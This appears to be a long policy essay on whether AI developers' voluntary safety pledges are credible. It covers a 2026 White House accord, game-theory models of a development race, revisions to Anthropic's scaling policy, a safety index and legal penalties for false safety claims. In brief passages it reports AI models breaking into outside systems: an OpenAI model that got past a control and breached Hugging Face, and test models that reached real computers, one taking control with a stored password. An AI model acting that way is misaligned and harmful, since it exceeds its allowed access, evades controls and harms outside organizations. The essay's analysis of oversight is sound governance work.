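The companies gave up very little by making the pledge. Gold (2026) reported in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* that the idea came from a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the White House lunch where the executives signed it. According to Stan (2026), in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, he said the result was something "the whole industry could come to". The companies were also already doing some of what they pledged. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs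 sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that top labs had internal controls, although the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had got past one of them.

The original text had no dates. The companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates on December 3, and the White House published them that evening. The first two columns below follow the list in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The third states when each step would be costly for an insincere developer.

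| Deadline | Step | Expensive for an insincere developer if |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | the team can stop a release |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | the auditor sees unreleased models and can publish what it finds |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | the timeline could hold up the next model |
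| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | current models fail the standards |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have the independent board committee meet and check whether the company is complying | the chief executive can't replace the committee's members |

An insincere developer could complete all five steps cheaply by avoiding these conditions. For example, it could hire an auditor but share very little information. Even a generous audit fee would be small relative to the value of a large developer. OpenAI was reportedly seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so an audit costing $50 million a year would be about 0.004% of that.

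The promise about hacking differs because it concerns what the models do, whatever procedures the company follows. To keep it, a developer might have to hold back a profitable model whose behavior it couldn't control. That would be expensive for an insincere developer, but even an insincere developer has its own reasons to stop its models from hacking strangers. OpenAI already faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach. The difference in cost between sincere and insincere developers may therefore be smaller than the cost itself. The December deadlines also require only a roadmap and internal standards for the controls, with no date by which the controls must work.

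The dates make some breaches easier to notice. From January 1, a journalist can ask each company for the name of its auditor. It will be harder to tell whether the audit is any good, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. According to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese news report, the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor still lack a full definition. A company could meet every deadline while monitoring only the areas where its models do well.

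The accord that Trump called "morally binding" has no penalties, and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Rugaber and colleagues reported that, on the day of the signing, Trump also promised that the government wouldn't limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails". That promise made a threat of new rules less believable.

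The administration may still be able to penalize companies informally. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, lead the task force (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). In October, the task force told labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A company that depends on the government for contracts or permits might take such a warning seriously. But outsiders don't know what the penalty would be, and it could depend on how well the company gets on with the president.

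Microsoft and Amazon declined to sign, although Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, were at the lunch. The companies may have objected to the terms, wanted more time with a text that was only days old, or seen little to gain. Their records don't suggest that they care less about safety than the companies that signed. On the 2023 commitments, Microsoft scored 73% and Amazon 67%, while Nvidia, which signed the accord, scored 50%. Because their reasons aren't known, their refusal is weak evidence about either company.

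### What a cheap pledge is good for

A pledge can be useful even if it doesn't reveal who is sincere, because it gives critics a standard the company has already accepted. If a company has promised to hire an auditor by December 31, a critic only has to show that it didn't, without first arguing that it should. Researchers could score the 2023 commitments because the companies had signed a text that could be divided into 30 parts.

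Wildeford adds that pledges can lead to law. Airlines adopted safety practices voluntarily through industry associations before American regulators wrote them into formal rules, and by then there was evidence that the practices worked. Courts may also use pledges before any new law exists, because they often judge whether a company was negligent by looking at what similar companies do. If most developers let outside auditors test their models for hacking, a company that skipped those tests would have more trouble defending itself after a break-in.

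The Seoul promise partly supports this, since some governments later made publishing a framework compulsory. The 2026 accord also says it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law, and Zuckerberg and Amodei called the accord "a start".

But a pledge can also take the place of a law. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) describes the accord as making industry self-regulation Washington's official response to the recent safety failures. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as a finished job. If legislators come to believe the problem is under control, a pledge that is only cheap talk could leave the public less safe than no pledge. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued after the signing that only legal liability, regulation and changes to the race between developers could reduce the risks.

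Both the critics' standard and the route to law depend on people continuing to pay attention. In 2018, after protests by its employees, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It dropped the promise in 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. Wildeford says companies that withdraw from such commitments face few immediate consequences. He also doubts there will be time to develop rules for AI gradually over decades, as happened with aviation.

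### Why promises need penalties in a race

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2022) used evolutionary game theory to study when pledges change behavior in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. In this kind of model, companies copy whichever strategies have been earning the most rather than calculating the best one, and the researchers work out which strategies become common.

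Two developers race for a large prize. A careful developer moves at speed 1, and one that skips precautions moves at a faster speed, *s*. If a careless developer wins, there is a probability *p* that a disaster wipes out everything it has gained. Suppose the prize is worth 100, *s* is 1.5 and *p* is 60%. The model averages gains over time, so finishing 1.5 times as fast multiplies the prize's value by 1.5. Leaving out small running costs and profits, the payoffs are:

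| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 50 | 0 |
| Developer is careless | 60 | 30 |

Each developer does better by being careless, but both would prefer the 50 they each get when both are careful to the 30 they each get when both are careless. Han and colleagues find that this conflict arises when the risk *p* is between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), or between 33% and 78% in this example. At lower risk, the two developers do better if both are careless, and at higher risk, carefulness spreads without any pledge.

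Now suppose the developers can promise each other to be careful. Honest signatories take precautions only if the rival has signed too. Without a penalty, a cheat can sign, race ahead and get 60, while the honest signatory gets nothing. Cheating is then as profitable as carelessness was before, and the pledge slows the cheat's rival down.

Han and colleagues therefore let honest signatories punish cheats by slowing them down, which also slows the punisher. In one version, the cheat's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's falls only from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher is now ahead. Signatories that punish cheats then become the most common type in the lower part of the conflict zone, while careful developers that never sign are the most common at higher risks. In another version, punishing a cheat reduces the punisher's speed from 1 to 0, and some cheats survive. The results are similar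 when an outside institution punishes the cheats.

Developers in the model can also refuse to sign and race openly without being punished. Han and colleagues count this as an advantage over punishing all carelessness, which would discourage risk-taking even when the risk is low and both developers gain from speed. Honest signatories can also tell from refusals which rivals to be wary of. The 2026 accord also left companies free to refuse, as Microsoft and Amazon did, but it has no penalty for those that sign and then break their pledge.

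The model includes only the developers' own gains and losses. If a disaster also harmed the public, carelessness could be bad for society even at risk levels where both developers would choose it, and the case for punishing companies that refuse to sign would be stronger. The model also assumes that signatories find out when a rival has cheated, which is much easier in a two-player game than in an industry where most testing happens in private. Han and colleagues suggest that when cheating is discovered, damage to the company's public reputation could serve as the punishment.

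## What it costs a developer to break its own safety policy

Neither the 2023 White House commitments nor the 2026 accord set a penalty for breaking them, and developers' own safety policies rarely do. Some laws now punish a developer for breaking its published framework, but for most of the time that frameworks have existed, the only punishment available was public disapproval. A developer's audience cost is what it loses when people who heard its promise punish it for breaking that promise. The term comes from research on leaders who publicly threaten war and then back down.

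### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose again that being believed is worth 100 to any developer, and that outsiders notice and punish only one breach in four. An insincere developer that plans to break its promise gains 100 by making it and expects to lose a quarter of the penalty. It breaks even at a penalty of 400, so only a larger penalty will deter it from making the promise.

A sincere developer intends to keep its promise but sees a 10% chance of being forced to break it, perhaps because a rival is about to drive it out of business. With a penalty just above 400, it expects to lose about 0.10 × 0.25 × 400 = 10, so promising still leaves it about 90 better off.

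Outsiders would find it hard to impose a penalty of 400. If they only stop believing the developer, it loses about 100, the value of being believed. For the loss to reach 400, employees would have to quit, customers cancel contracts, or legislators respond with new rules.

An escape clause lets a developer loosen a commitment without counting as having broken it. If such a clause gives the developer a plausible excuse for four in five breaches, the chance of punishment falls from 0.25 to 0.05. If the developer can also rewrite its policy in time to avoid four in five of the remaining breaches, the chance falls to 0.01.

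| Terms of the policy | Chance that outsiders punish a breach | Penalty needed to deter an insincere developer | What it gains from a false promise if the penalty is 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exceptions | 0.25 | 400 | 0 |
| Escape clause | 0.05 | 2,000 | 80 |
| Escape clause and freedom to amend | 0.01 | 10,000 | 96 |

The last row assumes that outsiders don't punish amendments. But a developer can hide a breach more easily than a change to a published policy. If outsiders always punished a developer for loosening its policy, a penalty just above 100 would be enough. So how well the freedom to amend protects an insincere developer depends on how outsiders react to amendments.

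### Anthropic's promise to pause

According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first frontier safety framework. It grouped the safeguards for each level of dangerous capability into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes its central promise that Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures.

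The promise had an escape clause from the start. At first it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor whose recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe. That exception might never have applied, but Anthropic widened it in version 2.0, in October 2024. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if any other frontier developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to regulate.

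Anthropic can also amend the policy. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission. Anthropic can publish the new text on the day it takes effect. The table draws mainly on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The wording of the weapons threshold comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

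| Version | What Anthropic loosened | What it added or tightened |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Full tests every six months, not three; wider escape clause | Threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; reports on capabilities and safeguards |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Threshold for helping state weapons programs |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | |
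| 3.0 (February 2026) | No promise to pause alone; stronger future security becomes a recommendation to the industry | Regular risk reports; public roadmap of safety goals |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | | Clearer statement that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it |
| 3.2 (April 2026) | | Trust can request outside review of risk reports |
| 3.3 (May 2026) | Threshold for novel weapons rises from AI that can "significantly help" to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts | |
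| 3.4 (July 2026) | Unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees, not to all cleared staff | Duty to disclose that a public report has redactions |

Some of the changes in version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy followed lapses in compliance. The company disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one area, its tests weren't designed to establish the sixfold safety margin the policy called for. It then doubled the testing interval and replaced the margin with a more general requirement. Anthropic said the lapses posed minimal risk, and outsiders might never have learned of them if it hadn't disclosed them.

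Version 3.0 made the largest change by separating what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to keep its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do, but it now lists security strong enough to stop a government from stealing a model among its recommendations for the industry.

Anthropic still commits to delaying models in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it must delay until it matches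 their safety measures.

Anthropic decides whether either situation exists. To accuse it of a breach, an outsider would need to know what Anthropic knew about its rivals' unreleased models. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to be punished for a breach, though it may intend to keep both commitments.

### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that a careful developer that paused alone would let its least careful rivals decide how fast AI advances, and could no longer do useful research on safety itself. Han and colleagues model a similar race, in which a careful developer with a careless rival gets nothing. In such a race, a promise to pause alone is hard to believe, even from a sincere developer. A promise to be careful if rivals are careful is easier to believe but protects the public less.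 Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

The thresholds were also harder to apply than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time the work was done. Williams and Freund add that a company has a reason not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so would force it to pause.

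Version 3.0 came just two weeks after Anthropic's admission about the threshold for automating AI research, which meant fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher. Crossing that threshold would have obliged Anthropic to publish a case explaining how it had reduced the risks. Version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the obligation. Anthropic may have removed them because the threshold was too vague to be useful, or because it was about to become inconvenient.

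Anthropic published a risk report with the new policy, arguing that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. Even if the report's argument was inadequate, the risk may still have been low.

### Did Anthropic let people believe too much?

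Critics mostly accept that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, but they complain that it let people believe the promise was firmer. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy tied the company to a mast. When someone complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic couldn't have read it. Hubinger later said he had been describing where the lines were, not claiming that they would never move. Semafor reported that a board member used the same image to explain version 3.0, describing it as a move to more flexible responses instead of "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

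According to Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, Anthropic benefited because its safety policy seemed firm. He said this helped the company dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments at a time when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded part of this. Thomas wrote that much of the first version, and many employees' statements about it, had presented "a much more ironclad view" of the commitments than version 3.0 does, and called this poor judgment. Thomas agreed that the policy played some role in recruitment, but said Anthropic had hoped voluntary commitments would make laws more likely, not less.

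Thomas also said that many staff could see early discussion of something like version 3.0 by January 2025. Anthropic had made no decision then, and thezvi reports that the board approved the change only "very recently" before its release. Still, outsiders kept relying on the old promise for about 13 months after employees had started discussing its replacement. A developer benefits from being believed while the promise stands, and it keeps that benefit when it amends the policy.

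Williams and Freund, writing on the blog of GovAI, an AI governance research organization, reacted badly to version 3.0 at first but became more positive. In their view, Anthropic could keep the promise and pause if necessary, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly. They prefer the last option because using the escape clause would have tempted the company to argue that its contribution to the risk was small, even if it wasn't. They also value the risk reports, which can cover models that Anthropic uses only internally.

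They remain worried that other companies will copy Anthropic's retreat but not its reports. Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and they think it could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. Losing the pause commitment bothered them less than it did others, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. It most disappointed the readers who had believed the promise.

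### What the change cost Anthropic

A developer that breaks its own safety policy most clearly loses the trust of people who follow AI safety closely. thezvi decided to treat Anthropic's future promises as statements of intent, and argued that the company should stop calling them "commitments". By November, Anthropic faced mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which it "once counted as its closest ally", according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. That criticism can't all be due to version 3.0, because people had also objected to Anthropic's military work, among other things.

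There is little sign that Anthropic lost staff over the change. Neither thezvi nor Williams and Freund mention anyone resigning. Thomas described feeling "something like mourning" for the spirit of the first version, but considered the new one an improvement. Some researchers may have decided not to apply to Anthropic, but that would leave no public record.

Customers don't seem to have left over it either. They buy access to current models, and Anthropic didn't lower its existing safeguards, so the change gave a bank or a software company little reason to switch. Investors still bought into Anthropic's huge public offering in November, though nobody knows what the company would have been worth if it had kept the promise. Revenue prospects probably mattered far more to investors than the safety policy, and some may have preferred a company that was freer to release models.

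In the example, an insincere developer's penalty for loosening a policy has to exceed 100, the value of having been believed. Anthropic's penalty was probably smaller than what it had gained, because most of the angriest people don't fund the company or buy from it. The penalty could still grow if Anthropic later needs skeptical researchers or officials to believe a new promise.

### How other developers left themselves room

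OpenAI's 2023 computing pledge had no escape clause, though its vague timing made a breach hard to establish. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework allowing it to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would announce any such adjustment. An announced adjustment is easier to notice than a missed pledge, but harder to punish because the company can cite the clause.

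In 2023, Google promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new models. In March 2025, it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available without a model card, the document that describes a model's testing and limits. It published one about three weeks later and justified the delay by calling the first release experimental. About 60 British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. The delay was public, but Google doesn't appear to have suffered for it beyond some bad publicity.

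xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and said it would revise it within three months. It missed that deadline and published the new version in August. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that the framework had no defined decision-maker and no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about release. A developer can hardly break such a policy, because the policy doesn't say what has to happen.

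### The Summer 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the index in July. It covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. The institute collected evidence up to June 3, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a survey, which five completed. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. They chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

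The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework | Status of its framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | Pause pledge weakened |
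| OpenAI | C | C+ | Pause pledge weakened |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Pause pledge weakened |
| Meta | D+ | C− | Pause pledge weakened |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | None published |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | None published |
| xAI | F | D | Published, with no clear decision-maker |
| DeepSeek | F | F | None published |
| Mistral | F | F | None published |

Four of the five companies with published frameworks had weakened a pause pledge, and those four also got the highest overall grades. Anthropic's overall grade was C+, the same as in the previous index, which came out before version 3.0. The grades cover much more than pause pledges, so they don't show that the reviewers excused the weakened pledges. But an insincere developer would conclude from this table that making a promise and weakening it later is better than never making one.

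Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalizes companies that release their models' weights and let customers add their own safety controls. A different panel might well have given different grades. The finding about pause pledges depends less on the panel's views, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a policy. The institute also says it had to assume companies' official reports were truthful, so its grades could miss concealed breaches.

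### Telling honest revision from reneging

Sincere developers also need to revise their policies. When Anthropic wrote the first version of its policy, models mostly answered questions in a chat window, and they now write and run code on their own. If outsiders imposed a penalty of 100 for every loosening, a sincere developer that saw a 50% chance of having good reasons to loosen its policy would expect to lose 50. It might then prefer to publish a policy as vague as xAI's framework. Outsiders therefore need a way to punish reneging without punishing honest corrections.

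The direction of a developer's changes is some evidence of its sincerity. Suppose a sincere developer that revises a costly requirement loosens it half the time, because the original was as likely to be too lax as too strict, while an insincere developer loosens it 90% of the time. After four loosenings in a row, an outsider who began with a 30% belief that the developer was sincere should lower it to about 4%. But the first frameworks may have been too ambitious, in which case even sincere developers would mostly loosen them. If they did so 80% of the time, the outsider's belief should fall only to about 21%.

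Anthropic's record is mixed. Versions 2.0 and 2.1 of its policy loosened some terms but also added capability thresholds. Since then, most of its additions have concerned reporting and review, while most of its loosening has concerned when it must stop and how secure its models must be. Requirements to stop or to secure models usually cost a developer more than reporting and review do, so one would expect this pattern from a company that wants to be open but doesn't want to be held back.

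Timing also matters, because moving a threshold is more suspicious just before a model reaches it than years in advance. In May 2026, Anthropic raised its threshold for novel weapons, saying that the new wording better tracked the threat it was worried about. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that its models might provide significant uplift to relevant threat actors but didn't meet the new threshold. The models might have met the old one. But under version 3.0 of its policy, crossing the old threshold would mainly have required Anthropic to extend existing protections to more uses and to advise policymakers, so changing the wording didn't let it avoid a pause.

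In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi predicts that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He would like developers to honor thresholds even then. A developer that did so would give up something of value to follow a rule it considered mistaken, which an insincere developer would be reluctant to do.

Someone outside the company could also judge whether a revision was justified. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, but The Next Web found after the August report that the Trust hadn't done so.

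Anthropic has met some of the goals that it explicitly declined to call commitments, including two by April. In October, it finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its safeguards against biological weapons, almost three months ahead of schedule, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). This is some evidence that Anthropic didn't drop the old promises just to do less, but it is limited because Anthropic chose the goals and judged whether it had met them, and none required it to hold back a model.

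A developer would give stronger evidence by holding back a model at real cost when its policy no longer required it. thezvi has promised to admit being wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period in a way that is "importantly costly". *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that on November 30 the company postponed its newest model by six weeks and said it might extend the delay in January.

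## Legal penalties for false or broken safety statements

When Anthropic loosened its policy, its critics could stop trusting it, but they couldn't fine it. Courts and regulators can fine a developer and force it to hand over internal documents that show what it knew.

A legal penalty for false statements is meant to cost dishonest developers more than honest ones, because a developer that tells the truth should pay nothing. Suppose again that being believed is worth 100, and that courts impose a penalty of 300 for a false claim about safety tests. If they catch half of all false claims, a lie costs 150 on average, which is more than it gains. If they also wrongly punish 5% of true claims, an honest developer pays 15 on average and still gains 85.

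This gap separates true statements from false ones, which isn't quite the same as separating sincere developers from insincere ones. An insincere developer that ran the tests to win a bank's business can say that it ran them without legal risk. Sincerity matters more to legal liability when the statement is a promise. Breaking a promise usually isn't fraud if the company originally meant to keep it, but making one with no intention of keeping it can be.

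### Deceiving customers

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. Under a policy that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted in 1983, a practice is deceptive if it involves a material statement or omission that is likely to mislead customers who are behaving reasonably. A statement or omission is material if it is likely to affect what customers buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

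The agency has long used this law against companies that broke voluntary promises. In the 1990s, most American websites had no duty to publish a privacy policy, but the FTC treated a false one as deceptive, starting with a case against the web host GeoCities in 1998. In 2004, it accused Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading program, of changing its privacy policy and then applying the new terms to data collected under the old ones.

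The Gateway case suggests that a developer is not entirely free to amend its safety policy, but the limit is probably weak. Gateway's customers had already handed over their data because they relied on the old promise, while a customer who bought access to last year's model loses much less if the developer loosens its rules for next year's.

Materiality is another obstacle. Parents may well choose a chatbot because its maker says it is safe for teenagers. It is harder to show that anyone bought a subscription because of a promise about biological weapons, since most of the people it protects are not customers.

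For a first offense, the FTC usually gets an order forbidding the company to repeat the deception, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision made it harder for the agency to also win refunds. The large penalties come if the company violates the order. It can then owe more than $50,000 per violation, and Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 privacy order.

State attorneys general enforce similar laws, often with fines for a first offense. Arkansas allows fines of up to $10,000 per violation. If a court counted each of 100,000 misled users as a separate violation, the maximum fine would be $1 billion.

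### Boasts that nobody can sue over

Under the doctrine of puffery, nobody can win a lawsuit over a boast that is so vague or so obviously a matter of opinion that no reasonable person would rely on it. In 2000, a federal appeals court decided that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery on its own.

Puffery is the legal counterpart of cheap talk, and the doctrine gives developers another reason to keep their boasts vague.

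Vague statements about ethics usually get this protection. In 2017, another appeals court rejected a suit that Hewlett-Packard investors brought after the company's chief executive violated its ethics code, because such codes are "inherently aspirational". But safety claims can lose the protection when a company repeats them to reassure people about a known danger, or backs them with figures. After an explosion killed 29 miners at a Massey Energy mine in 2010, a judge let investors sue over the company's statements about its safety record.

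Uber's safety claims were closer to the language AI developers use. Prosecutors in San Francisco and Los Angeles sued the company in 2014 for calling its background checks on drivers "industry-leading", although it didn't take fingerprints. Uber settled in 2016 for up to $25 million.

The table includes developers' own sentences on both sides of the line. Anthropic's include a slogan on its website (Anthropic, 2026), the description of its corporate structure in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and the summary of the Responsible Scaling Policy that it published in March 2025. OpenAI's come from its reply to a group of state lawsuits, quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The verdicts are predictions, since no court has ruled on any of these sentences.

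| Statement | Likely treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "AI research and products that put safety at the frontier" (Anthropic) | Puffery | No measurement could prove it false |
| A corporate structure "consistent with our commitment" to AI safety and responsibility (Anthropic) | Mostly puffery | The commitment is vague, though a false account of the structure itself would be actionable |
| "industry-leading age-specific protections" (OpenAI) | Could go either way | It is a common boast, but OpenAI added that many other AI products lack these protections, which someone could check |
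| "parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate model protections that exist today" (OpenAI) | Actionable if false | The features either exist or don't |
| "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without safeguards that keep risk acceptable (Anthropic) | Partly actionable | Training a model with no safeguards would be a clear breach, but Anthropic judged which risks were acceptable |

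A judge might dismiss a slogan as puffery when it appears at the bottom of a web page, but find the same slogan actionable in an advertisement that goes on to describe specific tests.

The puffery doctrine rests on the assumption that reasonable people ignore vague boasts. If customers believe them anyway, a developer can gain trust without legal risk. A careful but insincere developer would therefore pay lawyers to keep its claims vague, which costs far less than making them true.

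### Deceiving investors

A company that sells shares to the public must file a registration statement describing its business and risks. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if that document contains a material falsehood or leaves out a material fact needed to keep it from misleading them. The company is liable even for an innocent mistake. Investors can recover what they lost when the shares fell, up to the offering price, unless the company proves that the fall had other causes.

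Anthropic's offering raised more than $81 billion, which is roughly the most it could owe under section 11. Statements outside the registration statement, such as a blog post or an interview, come under Rule 10b-5. Investors who sue under that rule have to prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. The rule also covers private companies, so OpenAI's investors already have some protection.

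The law partly protects statements of opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false just because it proves wrong, but that it can mislead if the company omits important facts about how it formed the opinion. A developer that wrote "we believe our safeguards are adequate" could therefore be liable if its safety team had just reported that they weren't.

Securities law leaves a large gap in the enforcement of safety promises because it compensates investors only for their losses. If a developer secretly skips its safety tests and beats a rival to market, its shares may rise, and investors could sue only after the truth came out and the shares fell. A broken promise that harms people other than investors but makes money may never lead to a securities case.

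Before Anthropic filed its registration statement in October, The State of AI predicted how the filing would affect the company's public warnings: "The candor that has been free is about to acquire a price." *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the filing's risk factors ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

Several of those risk factors concern safety statements. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that any safety incident, "whether actual or perceived", could badly damage its business. Anthropic also wrote that its support for safety rules could slow its growth relative to competitors. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) highlights the company's warning that these positions could bring "disproportionate regulatory action".

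*Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects it may face claims for negligence, consumer protection violations and failure to warn. The company noted that courts haven't settled whether an AI system is a product or a service, which could affect how much Anthropic owes.

Risk factors are only weak evidence of sincerity. A company that warns of a danger is harder to sue if the harm occurs, so insincere companies include warnings too. But a warning can itself be misleading if the problem has already occurred. In 2021, an appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, for describing security problems as a possibility when it had already found one. Anthropic's lawyers may have had such cases in mind when they wrote that regulators "have and could continue to" use its disclosures against it.

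The filing also contained specific bad news. Almazora describes how a mistake during cybersecurity testing left models connected to the internet. Four of them reached real computer systems in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, and one used a stored password to take control of another organization's system. A developer writing a voluntary blog post could have left out such details at little legal risk.

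Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Liability may encourage a company to describe past incidents precisely but future dangers blandly.

### Laws that enforce a developer's own framework

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, closes part of the gap left by consumer and securities law because it can penalize a developer even if nobody bought anything or lost money. The law requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework and follow it. According to a legislative staff analysis of the bill, a developer could owe a penalty for failing to publish, making a banned statement, or not complying with its own framework.

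ZwillGen, a law firm, explains that large developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about compliance with their frameworks, and that neither they nor smaller frontier developers may make such statements about catastrophic risk. The law doesn't punish statements that were made in good faith and reasonable at the time.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a single incident must contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one of a few ways, such as an AI model helping someone build a biological weapon. A false claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers would therefore fall under consumer protection law.

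The law penalizes a developer for secretly departing from its framework, but the developer can still weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause would probably have been legal even if that promise had been in its California framework.

Only the state attorney general can sue under the law, for up to $1 million per violation depending on severity, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law also forbids companies to retaliate against employees who report catastrophic risks, which should make breaches easier to discover. Before passing the bill, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exemption, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

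New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

The European Union's approach relies more on what developers tell the regulator. Its AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Companies can show compliance by signing a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter agree to write a framework, follow it, and send it to the Commission's AI Office along with a report on each model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

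Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer for violating the Act or for giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Breaking the code is not an offense in itself. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The public may see only summaries of the documents, so the law does more to make a developer's private reports believable than its public ones.

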